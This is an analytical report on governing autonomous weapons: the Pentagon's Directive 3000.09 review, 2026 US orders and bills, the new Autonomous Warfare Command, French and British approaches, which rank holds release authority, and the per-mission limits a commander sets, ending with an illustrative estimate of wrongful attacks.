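A munition with software capable of independent search is still exempt from senior review as a semi-autonomous weapon if the force intends to use it only on targets that an operator has selected. A combatant commander who later wants to switch the search mode on must first get specific approval through the same review. Where a software setting separates the two uses, someone has to check that setting for the rule to work.

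A new version of an approved weapon needs another two approvals if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Approval for a munition that hunts tanks on open ground would probably not cover a version that hunts lorries in a town. The department never specified how large a difference counts as substantial. The working group can advise only when a service asks, so the service that wants the weapon is the first to judge whether a change is substantial.

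The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, records that Congress enacted a provision on notification of waivers under the directive. The provision does not stop the deputy secretary from granting a waiver.

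### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The department built the whole review around this phrase without defining it, so its meaning has to be inferred from what officials check. They check whether commanders and operators can exercise judgment in the weapon's intended "planning and employment processes". This wording allows the judgment to come before launch. A brigade commander exercises judgment by studying a stretch of plain, confirming that only enemy armour is there and giving the munition thirty minutes to search it, even if nobody can contact the munition afterwards.

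The officials also check that a weapon unable to finish its attack within the intended time and area will either break it off or obtain more input from an operator. If the munition has no link to an operator, it must be able to break off the attack by itself. Its operators must also have a display that trained people can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

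The department's standard throughout is what the "commander and operator" intended, but it does not specify the commander's rank. Suppose a division wants its munitions to attack only tanks near a bridge, while the brigade below sets them to attack every military vehicle in the valley. Destroying a fuel lorry would then match the brigade commander's intent but not the division commander's. The reviewers can confirm that the weapon works as set, but they have no rule for deciding whose settings should prevail.

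The department sensibly defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the aims of the mission, and it adds that a weapon that never fires would not be the right answer. The three senior officials decide what is acceptable in general when they approve the weapon. A commander then decides again for a particular village, probably with much less information about how the software performed in tests.

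### The orders and bills of 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment of AI. It required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. Agencies also had to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system on which American forces depend, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under this rule, a manufacturer could not keep its own switch for turning off a munition's search mode. The memorandum criticised competitors for neglecting human oversight, but it set no standard for how much human judgment an American weapon needs.

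The 90 days ended on 3 September. That week, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* still described the update as a future opportunity. No replacement seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is the best guide to current policy, though it may be incomplete because the memorandum also called for a classified annex.

The main argument about the update concerns its scope. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and picks targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive would then cover the target-ranking program at brigade headquarters, which neither its present version nor the French opinion covers. Lawmakers in the House of Representatives took a milder approach. According to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air &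 Space Forces Magazine, their draft of the annual defence bill directed the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that recommends targets or otherwise materially influences decisions on force.

The Senate Armed Services Committee went further on the weapons themselves in its June draft of the fiscal year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The draft would have written the directive's review process into statute. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee also tried to specify what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or terminate, have a fail-safe for manual control, give controllers enough data to monitor them, and keep records of how they selected targets. The committee added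 a repository for failures and near misses, and a ban on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These requirements could be stricter than the directive. The Pentagon's three officials can approve a munition that has no link after launch. Such a munition seems unlikely to meet a requirement for supervision and intervention, unless lawyers decided that choosing the search area counted as supervision. But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was not trying to discourage autonomous weapons. It would also have relied on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

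Much of the text came from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the committee also used large parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot. Kelly's stand-alone bill, the U.S. Senate's *To establish requirements for human judgment in the use of force* (2026), dates from 4 June, the day before the presidential memorandum. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) that his amendment would effectively override the ordered update by keeping humans in the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

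Writing the directive into law would probably have less effect than claimed. A statute would stop the defense secretary from unilaterally abolishing the senior review, but it would not require a person to approve each strike, because the directive has never required that. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly himself voted against it because of its cost and the administration's conduct of the war with Iran.

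On 8 December, the House Armed Services Committee released a 4,110-page defence authorization bill that reflects House-Senate agreement. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) calls it the final version, but neither chamber had passed it by then, and the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation. The procurement and research titles of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) include three sections on autonomy. Section 113 concerns standards for networked, autonomous weapons against small drones, section 226 concerns autonomy requirements for uncrewed surface vessels, and section 241 concerns a plan and report on drone-centred reconnaissance formations and autonomous capabilities.

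None of the three headings mentions human judgment or the senior review. This does not show whether the Senate's rules survived, because Congress put its last two provisions on approving such weapons, sections 1066 and 1061 of earlier acts, in a later title. It is too early to say whether Kelly's language was enacted or dropped.

| Measure | Status on 8 December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
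| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No public replacement | Binds the Pentagon, whose leaders can rewrite it |
| White House memorandum | In effect | Binds agencies; gives nobody a right to enforce in court |
| Section 1061 of the 2026 defence act | Enacted | Law |
| Kelly's stand-alone bill | Introduced in June | None |
| Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons | Approved in committee | None, unless the final act includes them |
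| Defence authorisation bill for 2027 | Text released, vote still to come | None yet |

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The details officials have released so far suggest that it will mainly buy, build and prepare autonomous weapons, although its name implies a headquarters that will decide how they fight.

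In the American system, the military services organise, train and equip forces, and combatant commands use them. Hegseth promised the new Autonomous Warfare Command "service-like authorities", which are for organising, training and equipping. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants to combine procurement with operations so that troops and engineers can adapt drones together in short cycles. Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, report that an interim team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command and that each service will have a component command under the new command.

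Under an internal Pentagon memo of 30 November, the Autonomous Warfare Command's approved mission is to bring the services and manufacturers together to produce affordable uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and to "deliver persistent combat power". Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists the deadlines. Project Agincourt is to discuss acquisition and service-like authorities with Congress by 31 December, the Pentagon is to nominate a four-star commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A new unified combatant command needs legislation. If none is passed, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

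Neither the command's mission nor its announced plans give it release authority over weapons in another commander's theatre or engagement authority over targets. The term "combat power" is vague enough to allow an operational role later. The Senate committee's draft described a similar organisation, responsible for training, doctrine and, through other commands, "operational employment". It was also unclear whether the command was required or only allowed. The Arms Control Association described a mandate to create it, while the Senate Armed Services Committee described its own bill as "permitting" one.

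US Special Operations Command is a useful comparison because it both develops equipment and uses forces. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 lists the head of US Special Operations Command alongside the service secretaries among those who develop autonomous weapons and submit them for review. If the new command follows that model, it will submit weapons to the three senior officials for review rather than replace them. It could still have considerable influence over the degree of control by choosing a munition's default settings, writing its doctrine and training its operators.

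The promise of rapid adaptation may also conflict with the review. Hegseth wants to move decisions and money closer to frontline units, which is subsidiarity applied to procurement. But a unit that retrains its drones every two weeks could soon have a weapon that differs substantially from the one officials approved. Either someone would have to keep returning to the Pentagon for approval, or the services would come to interpret "substantially" so that fewer changes need review.

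A smaller organisation already has almost the same name as the planned national headquarters. In April, U.S. Southern Command's *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) announced a regional body that is to use autonomous systems itself. It belongs to a combatant command, so it is much closer to decisions on use than the planned headquarters.

### French qualification and British risk owners

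The American officials approve a whole weapon for an intended use. In guidelines G13 and G18 of its 2021 opinion, the French Defense Ethics Committee concentrated instead on qualifying a weapon's critical functions, which means formally finding, after tests, that they meet their requirements. The committee wanted the effort put into qualifying each function to depend on the function's impact and on how closely people supervise it.

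For the brigade's munition, this would separate functions that an overall approval might lump together. Software that plans a route can do limited harm, so it needs only modest testing. Software that recognises tanks has a strong impact, but an operator who confirms each strike may catch its mistakes. If the operator no longer confirms each strike, the same software needs the most demanding tests.

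Limiting commanders to the uses for which engineers qualified the software is clearer than requiring "appropriate" judgment. If engineers qualified the recognition software only for use with a human check, a brigade commander who removes the check is using it in a way nobody has qualified. But this test can give credit for poor supervision. An operator who approves every target within two seconds still counts as a supervisor on paper, and engineers may have tested the software less thoroughly because an operator would be checking the targets.

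The British Ministry of Defence relied more on making named people responsible. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, an internal rulebook published in 2024, assigns AI risk to senior owners, with more serious risks going to more senior people. Each major defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The rulebook applies to military AI generally, so even a program that only ranks targets has a risk owner, an advantage over both the American directive and the French opinion.

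A named owner also helps in large programmes, where often many people sign and nobody feels responsible. The American procedure names offices too, but they decide at two points, after which the service that owns the weapon is responsible for monitoring it. The British owner remains responsible for a risk as it changes. However, owning a risk is different from commanding a weapon. The officer who accepted the risk of misidentification may be hundreds of miles from the captain who launches the munition, and accepting that risk does not establish when the captain must ask permission.

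### Rules for buying and rules for using

Critics can argue that limits set before fielding govern the acquisition of weapons but do little to govern their use. In the American directive, the dated decisions, named officials and detailed checks all come before a weapon reaches a unit. After that, combatant commanders must use it in keeping with its design, testing, training and approval, and must follow the law and the rules of engagement. The department does not require a colonel's permission to launch a munition that searches for targets by itself, or a general's for one that searches near a town, so under the directive a lieutenant may launch either if the use falls within the approval.

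The argument for leaving these decisions to commanders is that officials in Washington or Paris cannot know in advance which plain will be empty or how fast an enemy will jam communications links. A rule that only a general may order autonomous search might be prudent in a counter-insurgency but ruinous for a brigade facing an armoured division. Broad wording lets the same approved weapon be used in both situations, and armies already have orders and rules of engagement to set the remaining limits. The French committee made much the same choice when it left the degree of control to the command.

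The reply is a strong argument against fixing one rank for every war, but it does not justify leaving the rank unspecified. The Pentagon could set a default rank when it approves a weapon and let a theatre commander change it. This would preserve flexibility and give new units a starting point.

The officials who approve a weapon also know which conditions it was never tested in, and its users may not. If the tests covered tanks in a desert, a brigade commander in a wet forest needs to know this before he decides how much to leave to the software. The directive requires training that explains a weapon's limitations, but whether that training reaches the division commander and his staff, who may be setting the limits, depends on the service.

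## Which rank may order a weapon's use

The Pentagon has not fixed which rank may launch an approved munition that searches for its own targets, but armed forces have faced the same question with other weapons for decades. They generally tie the authority to use a weapon to the harm it can do. In the United States, only the President can order the use of a nuclear weapon, while a company commander can usually order his own mortars to fire. For the weapons in between, a sensible rule of thumb is to give the decision to a commander who is responsible for everyone who would suffer if it turned out badly.

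### Scatterable mines

Scatterable mines are a close model for the brigade's munition, because once a unit has laid them, nobody chooses when they go off or who sets them off. Aircraft, artillery or ground dispensers scatter them without a clear pattern, often on ground the enemy holds. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), they destroy themselves after 4 hours to 15 days, depending on the system.

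A minefield endangers civilians, but it can also obstruct the army that laid it. Suppose a battalion scatters mines across a valley to protect its flank, without knowing that its division plans to counter-attack through the valley the next morning. Mines with a four-hour life will be gone by then, but mines with a 15-day life will stop the division's own tanks. The battalion commander can judge the short-lived minefield fairly well because it mostly affects his own fight, but to judge the long-lived one he would need to know the division's plans, which he may never have seen.

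The US Army's 1998 mine-warfare manual, FM 20-32, applied this reasoning to fixed levels of command. The corps commander held authority over all scatterable mines in his area and could delegate it. How far down it could go depended mainly on whether the mines self-destructed within 24 hours. Newer manuals may set the levels slightly differently.

| Type of scatterable mine | Lowest level that would normally hold the authority |
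|---|---|
| Ground- or artillery-delivered, active for more than 24 hours | Brigade |
| Ground- or artillery-delivered, active for 24 hours or less | Battalion |
| Dropped by jets, any duration | Corps or above, depending on who assigns the aircraft their missions |
| Laid by helicopter, any duration | The commander in charge of the helicopters |
| Dispensed from a portable box to protect a unit's own position | Company |

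A company may use the portable box because the soldiers who set it up stay nearby and can detonate the mines by remote control. So the Army let a lower rank order the weapon's use when that rank kept more control over it afterwards.

The Department of War (2025), as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, gave the decision to a much higher level of command than any of these. Under its interim landmine policy of 2 December 2025, combatant commanders may approve the use of self-destructing mines "in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances". They don't need permission from the secretary, Pete Hegseth, but must notify him as soon as practicable afterwards. The policy stays in force until Hegseth signs a new one. He asked for a recommendation within 90 days and expected the new policy to leave the authority with the combatant commanders.

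The department did not specify how far a combatant commander may delegate this approval. The most workable reading is that he decides whether a campaign may use such mines at all, and lower commanders then decide on particular minefields. Otherwise, a four-star general would have to approve even a minefield protecting one battalion's flank.

Below that level, a unit has to ask twice. *Scatterable Minefield Request*, from the unofficial soldiers' website Army Study Guide, describes a first request for permission to plan the minefield. That permission does not include release authority, which the unit normally gets later, when it sends a warning 30 minutes before laying the mines and the higher commander acknowledges it and approves.

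Asking for approval twice lets the superior do the slow work early, such as checking whether the mines would block a neighbour's route. In the last half hour he only has to confirm that nothing important has changed. A division could treat a searching munition the same way, approving the plan on Monday and the launch on Wednesday. But the enemy may jam the link in that last half hour, so the division has to decide beforehand whether the brigade may launch if it gets no reply.

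### Deveraux's four pillars

In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph the US Army War College published in January, Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should write similar rules for autonomous weapons. He complains that Directive 3000.09 gives developers a clear process but commanders very little guidance, and he counts nearly two dozen uses of the word "appropriate" in it. He also thinks the debate over humans "in the loop" has become fixed on the final moments of a strike, although people exercise most of their judgment earlier, when they plan the mission and decide to launch. His rules for that earlier stage have four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

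Certification means that people must qualify on these weapons before planning for their use or operating them. One organisation would be responsible for the training and doctrine, and Deveraux suggests the Army's artillery or aviation centre. Operators would earn a formal skill code, separate from the one the Army already gives engineers of autonomous systems. He would model the course on the one for joint fires observers, who help direct artillery and air strikes, because that course combines classroom work with graded simulated missions.

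Deveraux wants the Pentagon to say plainly what a commander must do before launch. He would accept a lawful planning process, carried out by a staff trained and certified on the weapon, as "appropriate" human judgment. The commander with release authority could then launch the munition even if nobody could contact it afterwards.

The department would forbid a few things outright, perhaps attacks on people or on wheeled military vehicles that software could confuse with civilian ones. Deveraux prefers bans to a short list of permitted targets, because a list containing only tracked vehicles and air-defence systems would make the weapons much less useful. Staffs would work through a checklist to set the remaining limits for each mission. They would also have to state in the order why the situation called for an autonomous weapon, for example because the enemy was jamming communications or the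 unit had no air support.

Accountability covers what happens after an unintended attack. Units would report and investigate it with help from technical experts, and the Pentagon might keep a mishap database like the one it uses for aviation safety. Deveraux writes that the Army need not fire a commander or an operator whenever a mission goes wrong. An officer who expects one misidentified lorry to end his career will probably ask permission for everything, even when he has been delegated the authority to decide.

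### Release authority at the top, or further down

Deveraux concedes that it would be easy to let only the defence secretary or a combatant commander release these weapons. He objects that this would "turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon", and that forces would then use it less. He doesn't spell out the steps, but they can be inferred. A combatant commander can consider only a few requests a day, so brigades would stop asking except for the most valuable targets. Their planners would stop relying on a munition that might be cleared for launch only after the tanks had driven away. A very senior officer would also have approved each launch, so opponents and allies would have reason to read a political message into it.

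He would instead vary release authority by theatre and type of weapon, as the Army does with scatterable mines and its long-range tactical missiles. Authority over the most controversial systems, which would operate deep in enemy territory, could rest with a division or a joint task force (a headquarters that commands forces from several services). Authority over less controversial ones could rest with a brigade or even a battalion.

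Two of his imagined missions show roughly how this would work. In one, standing theatre orders or rules of engagement authorise a headquarters to send munitions that search far behind the front for rocket launchers and command posts. In another, a swarm of small drones protects a ground unit by flying into enemy drones. The mission commander's order sets out when a certified operator may activate the swarm, and higher levels can restrict where it flies. The operator normally supervises it on a tablet, but the commander on the ground can relieve him of that duty if the unit is about to be overrun.

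In the second mission, a fairly junior commander loosens the degree of control at the worst moment of the battle. Deveraux can defend this because the swarm attacks other drones, and a mistake would usually destroy a machine. The same permission would be much harder to defend for a munition that attacks vehicles on a road full of refugees.

The scale's main weakness is that he never defines "controversial". Distance behind the enemy's front is a poor measure of harm, since a munition searching for radars in a distant desert may endanger fewer civilians than one circling a village that a battalion is defending. The mine rules worked better in this respect because anyone can check whether a mine will last more than 24 hours, whereas two officers could disagree about whether a weapon is controversial. A usable scale for searching munitions would need similar measures, such as the kinds of target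 allowed, the number of civilians likely to be nearby and whether anyone can call the weapon back.

The December landmine policy is also in some tension with Deveraux's argument. He cites scatterable mines as a model of delegated authority, but the department had just given combatant commanders the authority to approve them. The two positions are compatible if a combatant commander approves the use of a weapon for a whole campaign and a brigade then orders each launch, but not if the commander has to approve every use.

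### Robert Work's principles

Deveraux takes much of his account of human judgment from Robert Work, who was deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017. Work set out seven principles in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. In summary, they are:

1. A responsible human chain of command must guide and oversee any use of these weapons, and set the objectives and limits.
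2. Only humans may decide to start a sequence of actions that could kill someone, and this includes activating an autonomous weapon.
3. Nobody can transfer responsibility for the use of force to a machine.
4. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must know enough about it, the target and the surroundings to judge whether an attack is lawful.
5. Once a human has started the sequence, the weapon may finish it without further oversight, within authorised bounds.
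6. An attack meets the standard of appropriate human judgment if it follows directly from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack.
7. Commanders must act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving, and investigate unintended attacks on noncombatants.

Work's argument for the sixth principle uses the example of a bomb that releases 40 submunitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle within seconds. If a human had to approve every strike, the force would need 40 operators for one bomb. This is a good argument against always requiring approval for each strike, but it is less convincing for a munition that searches for half an hour, because a single operator might have time to look at each target.

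Work's seven principles require a chain of command but don't specify which rank in it should make the decision, and Deveraux's scale fills that gap. The fourth principle, however, can help decide who should hold release authority, and it gives different results from a test based on harm. It requires the person who authorises a weapon to understand its expected performance and the doctrine for its use, and to know the target, the surroundings and whether noncombatants are present. A combatant commander may have a good summary of the weapon's performance and doctrine but almost no information on the rest. A battalion commander near the target may know the ground well but have only a vague idea of how the software performs in fog.

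An army that took the principle literally would have to brief the general properly before each launch or give the decision to somebody who already had the information. This favours letting lower levels of command decide on ordinary targets, but not where they lack information about allies or the wider campaign.

Work also describes a weapon that defence leaders did not let a commander of any rank use. In the years after the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, a small munition that could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for missile launchers. It passed its tests, but defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially with larger search areas or longer missions. They could have fielded it and let only a senior general release it. Their refusal makes sense if the danger lay in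 what the munition might find after launch, since a general could not have corrected that any better than a captain.

### Tightening a superior's limits

Release authority determines who may order the launch, but several levels of command can still restrict what the weapon does. American rules of engagement generally let a subordinate tighten his superior's limits but not loosen them; for more freedom, he has to ask the level that set the limit. Self-defence complicates this a little, because the same rules leave every commander the right and duty to defend his unit.

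The landmine policy shows the same pattern at the top of the hierarchy. An international protocol requires remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to have self-destruct mechanisms. The Department of War went further and required all activated mines to self-destruct within 30 days, however they are laid. It left more specific limits to the rules of engagement for each operation. Deveraux proposes that the department similarly set broad target restrictions for autonomous weapons, which operational commanders would refine for each weapon and phase of a battle.

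A weapon may carry out only the attacks that every level of command permits. Suppose the department forbids attacks on people and the theatre commander also forbids attacks on wheeled vehicles. The division then permits only attacks on tanks and tracked air-defence vehicles. The brigade commander knows that an allied unit nearby drives the same model of tank as the enemy, so he forbids attacks on tanks as well. His munitions may now attack only tracked air-defence vehicles. If he later wants to add fuel lorries, the division's consent will not be enough, because the theatre commander's ban on wheeled vehicles still applies.

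This rule partly answers the question that the French committee left open when it wrote that "the command" defines the degree of control. Every level defines it, but senior commanders set the outer limits and the lowest commander chooses the actual setting within them. When a brigade's settings are wider than its division wanted, the rule makes them invalid if the division stated its wish as a limit in its order.

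The rule does not guarantee subsidiarity, though. The brigade commander has real discretion if the outer limits are wide, but if the division has already confined the munition to one type of vehicle on one road, he can only restrict it further or not use it. Caution can also build up, because each level may add a safety margin without knowing that the levels above have already added theirs.

It can also be hard to tell which setting is stricter. A brigade commander might offer to have an operator confirm every strike if the division lets him attack lorries. This would increase human control over each attack but widen the range of targets. Under the rule he has to ask, even if his proposal would put fewer civilians at risk than the division's original settings. In air defence, stricter settings are not necessarily safer.

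### When the threshold moves down

Within hours of the Hamas attack on 7 October 2023, Israel's military leadership let mid-ranking officers approve more dangerous strikes in Gaza, the New York Times reported in December 2024. The order allowed them to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, and extended such strikes to low-ranking fighters. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, the newspaper found, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt. Sometimes they could risk up to five civilians, and the limit seldom reached ten or more.

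People, not autonomous weapons, ordered these strikes, so the case is no evidence about how well such weapons behave. It is relevant because a force that ties release authority to expected harm has to choose a threshold. Raising that threshold lets officers accept more harm in each strike, and their superiors stop seeing the strikes that fall below the new line.

A threshold for each strike also does not limit the total number of civilians put at risk. If a mid-ranking officer approved 50 strikes, each expected to endanger 15 civilians, he would put 750 people at risk without having to consult a superior. The Israeli leadership seems to have recognised something like this problem. According to the newspaper, a further order on 8 October capped the number of civilians that strikes could endanger at 500 a day, but the leadership removed the cap two days later.

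The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently followed the law. It called the conflict unprecedented and pointed to the scale of the Hamas attack, the way fighters hid among civilians and the extensive tunnels under Gaza. Those circumstances can explain why commanders needed faster approvals, but not, by themselves, why the threshold should be 20, since a force can also speed up decisions by adding senior officers to the approval desk.

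The rule against loosening a superior's limits gives no protection in such a case, because the superiors loosened their own limits. An officer could still have refused strikes that the order allowed, but a subordinate who is stricter than his general a few hours after a massacre is likely to be under strong pressure to relent. A similar order could be more dangerous with automated weapons. If a division widened the range of permitted targets for every munition at once, no officer further down would review each attack and have the chance to refuse it.

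### Rank and knowledge of the weapon

The strongest objection to delegating by rank is that rank is a poor measure of how well an officer understands the system. Armies promote officers for leadership, experience and results, mostly with older weapons. A colonel with 20 years in artillery may have spent an hour reading the munition's manual, while a sergeant in his brigade has flown the munition every week. If the decision goes up to the colonel, the person making it may therefore know less about what the weapon will do.

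Experience also seems to affect how far people trust uncrewed weapons. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) describes a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider of the American troops who guide air strikes from the ground. The troops saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft, but those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. The survey was limited and cannot show whether the experienced troops were better judges of drones or had simply grown used to them. Either way, a senior officer with no experience of a weapon may limit its use based on a general feeling about machines.

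Deveraux's answer is to certify that the people planning and operating the mission understand the weapon. The commander would still make the decision by virtue of his rank. In Deveraux's imagined deep attack, the certified people are the planners at the headquarters in charge, and AI technicians could give the commander further advice. Commanders already rely in a similar way on lawyers and engineers, whose work they could not do themselves.

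It only partly meets the objection, because Deveraux does not clearly require the commander to be certified. An uncertified general could overrule a certified sergeant, or approve a plan without understanding a crucial warning in it. CNAS's fourth principle is stricter, since it applies to anyone who authorises a weapon's use. An army could make release authority depend on both rank and a current qualification. A brigade commander without that qualification would then have to pass the decision to a qualified deputy or up to the division.

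That arrangement could also leave the army short of qualified officers. A brigade headquarters and three battalions, each working in three shifts, would need at least 12, plus more to cover leave and casualties. If the army trained only four, the battalions would have release authority on paper, but brigade or higher headquarters would still make most of the decisions. Software updates would make the shortage worse, because an officer who qualified on last year's version may not know how this year's distinguishes a tank from a tractor. The army would have to decide which updates require a new test, and people who want the weapon in use quickly would have a reason to call every update minor.

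## What a commander fixes for each mission

An officer who holds release authority must still decide what the munition may do on each flight. His decisions, along with any limits set by his superiors, make up the mission framework, which covers the targets, area, duration, conditions and rules of engagement for one mission. His staff might write it with a checklist like Deveraux's. He can change any part of the framework before launch by telling the operator, but after launch he can change only what the munition's design and radio link allow.

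International negotiators have drawn up a similar list. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a non-binding draft by a UN group of government experts, would have states limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. It would also have them ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes support for using the group's work as a basis for negotiations. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that states agreed in November to hold talks.

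### The six limits

Engineers decide which targets a munition can recognise by writing target profiles. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, describes these profiles as criteria such as heat, weight, speed or electromagnetic signature. The commander chooses among the profiles and may also be able to choose how much evidence the munition needs before it attacks. Wood (2026), of Hamburg University of Technology, imagines an anti-tank weapon with radar, microphones and ground vibration sensors. A commander might switch off the vibration sensors where the soil is soft, because tanks hardly shake it. He might require every sensor to indicate a tank where there are also bulldozers in the area.

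If engineers qualified the recognition software with all its sensors working, switching one off seems closer to changing the software's field of employment than to settling a detail of the mission. The French committee wanted a regulated process for changes to that field.

The brigade commander draws the area's boundary on the map, normally inside the ground his division has given him, and marks places such as schools and hospitals that the munition must not attack. The munition's battery limits how long it can operate, and he can set a shorter time. The hour of launch also matters. Wood suggests that a weapon unable to tell tanks from farm machinery could be acceptable at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out on their vehicles.

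A loitering munition destroys itself in its first attack, so a limit on the number of engagements matters mainly for swarms and for drones that carry several weapons. Suppose a commander launches six munitions but wants at most three attacks. The munitions then have to share data by radio on what they have hit, and if the enemy jams the radios, all six may attack. Launching only three is safer, though three may not find tanks that six would have found.

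Engineers also build in ways for the weapon to break off its mission, and before launch the commander sets the values that trigger them. SIPRI mentions stopping, self-destructing and returning to a chosen area if the weapon malfunctions or strays outside its limits.

A commander needs to specify what a munition does if it loses contact, because it may otherwise be working perfectly. An enemy with a jammer can defeat a munition that flies home when the link drops, but nobody can call off one that continues. A commander might reasonably let it search for another ten minutes over an empty plain but have it break off at once near a village. The UN draft allows both choices, since it accepts either timely deactivation or a built-in mechanism such as self-destruction.

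The table shows who would hold each decision under the French guidelines. The committee named no ranks, so the middle column is an interpretation.

| Limit | Who sets it before launch | Who may change it after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Target types | Higher levels rule some out; the launching commander chooses from the rest | The chain of command |
| Area | The launching commander, inside the boundary he was given | The chain of command |
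| Duration | The launching commander, up to what the battery allows | The chain of command |
| Number of engagements | The launching commander, by a cap or by how many he launches | The chain of command |
| Conditions for breaking off | The launching commander, using mechanisms the engineers built | The chain of command; the software only applies them |
| Action on losing contact | The launching commander, from the options the engineers built | Nobody until the link returns |

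### French guidelines G5 to G8

The Defense Ethics Committee devoted four guidelines to the mission framework and to changes in it:

- **G5:** Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission in progress or cancel the mission. The command must also evaluate the consequences of the weapon's lethal actions.
- **G6:** The command defines a framework for each mission. A PALWS should never operate without one, and should never be able to leave it unless the chain of command intervenes.
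- **G7:** In an urgent situation, someone must alert the chain of command, which must explicitly validate any new framework.
- **G8:** One PALWS should not be able to give another a mission outside the initial framework unless the chain of command has validated it first.

The committee saw a tactical advantage in weapons that adapt quickly, but also a risk that they would depart from doctrine. In G8, it had in mind machine-learning software that could change its own rules, or another weapon's, during a mission. It suggested allowing such learning only when the weapon is not in use.

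These guidelines mainly limit what commanders may leave to software. A captain is part of the chain of command, so on a loose reading the captain who launched the munition could also give it new targets. On a strict reading, only the level of command that set the framework could replace it. The rule against loosening a superior's limits suggests a sensible middle course, in which the captain could validate any new framework that stays within his division's limits but would have to ask for one that exceeds them.

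Even the loose reading takes some decisions away from people near the target. A seaman on an aircraft carrier could abort a landing himself, but under G5 a soldier who sees children beside the tank would have to persuade a commander to cancel the attack. A force could avoid this by specifying in the framework that the munition breaks off its attack whenever an authorised observer sends a signal. The observer would then trigger a condition that the commander had already chosen.

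G7 also denies the munition a freedom that mission command gives people. A platoon leader whose radio has failed may depart from orders that no longer make sense, as long as he serves his commander's aim. The committee made no such exception for a weapon that has lost communications. If the tanks drive 500 metres past the boundary while the enemy is jamming the link, the munition must not attack them.

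When a swarm needs human approval depends largely on how the commander wrote the framework. A drone that finds tanks in the next valley may direct a second drone there if the valley is already in the second drone's framework. Otherwise a human must approve the move first. A commander who wants fewer requests for approval can include the next valley from the start, and perhaps the one after it. This would still comply with all four guidelines, but they would protect fewer people.

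### What a larger area and a longer search cost

An illustrative calculation shows how quickly a generous framework adds risk. Suppose a brigade sends munitions to search 50 square km of farmland for tanks over four hours. There are 0.2 civilian vehicles per square km, so 10 are in the area at any time. Other vehicles replace them every hour, which means that the munitions encounter 40 over the whole search. If the software mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks and attacks each one it mistakes, then:

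Expected wrongful attacks = 0.2 × 50 × 4 × 0.01 = 0.4

That is two wrongful attacks in every five such missions. With 10 square km and one hour, the figure falls to 0.02, or one in every 50 missions.

| Area | Duration | Civilian vehicles encountered | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 square km | 4 hours | 40 | 0.4 |
| 50 square km | 1 hour | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10 square km | 4 hours | 8 | 0.08 |
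| 10 square km | 1 hour | 2 | 0.02 |

These figures assume the brigade has enough munitions to carry out every mistaken attack. A single munition can attack only once, and its chance of hitting a civilian vehicle during the long search is about 33%, or less if it could find a tank first.

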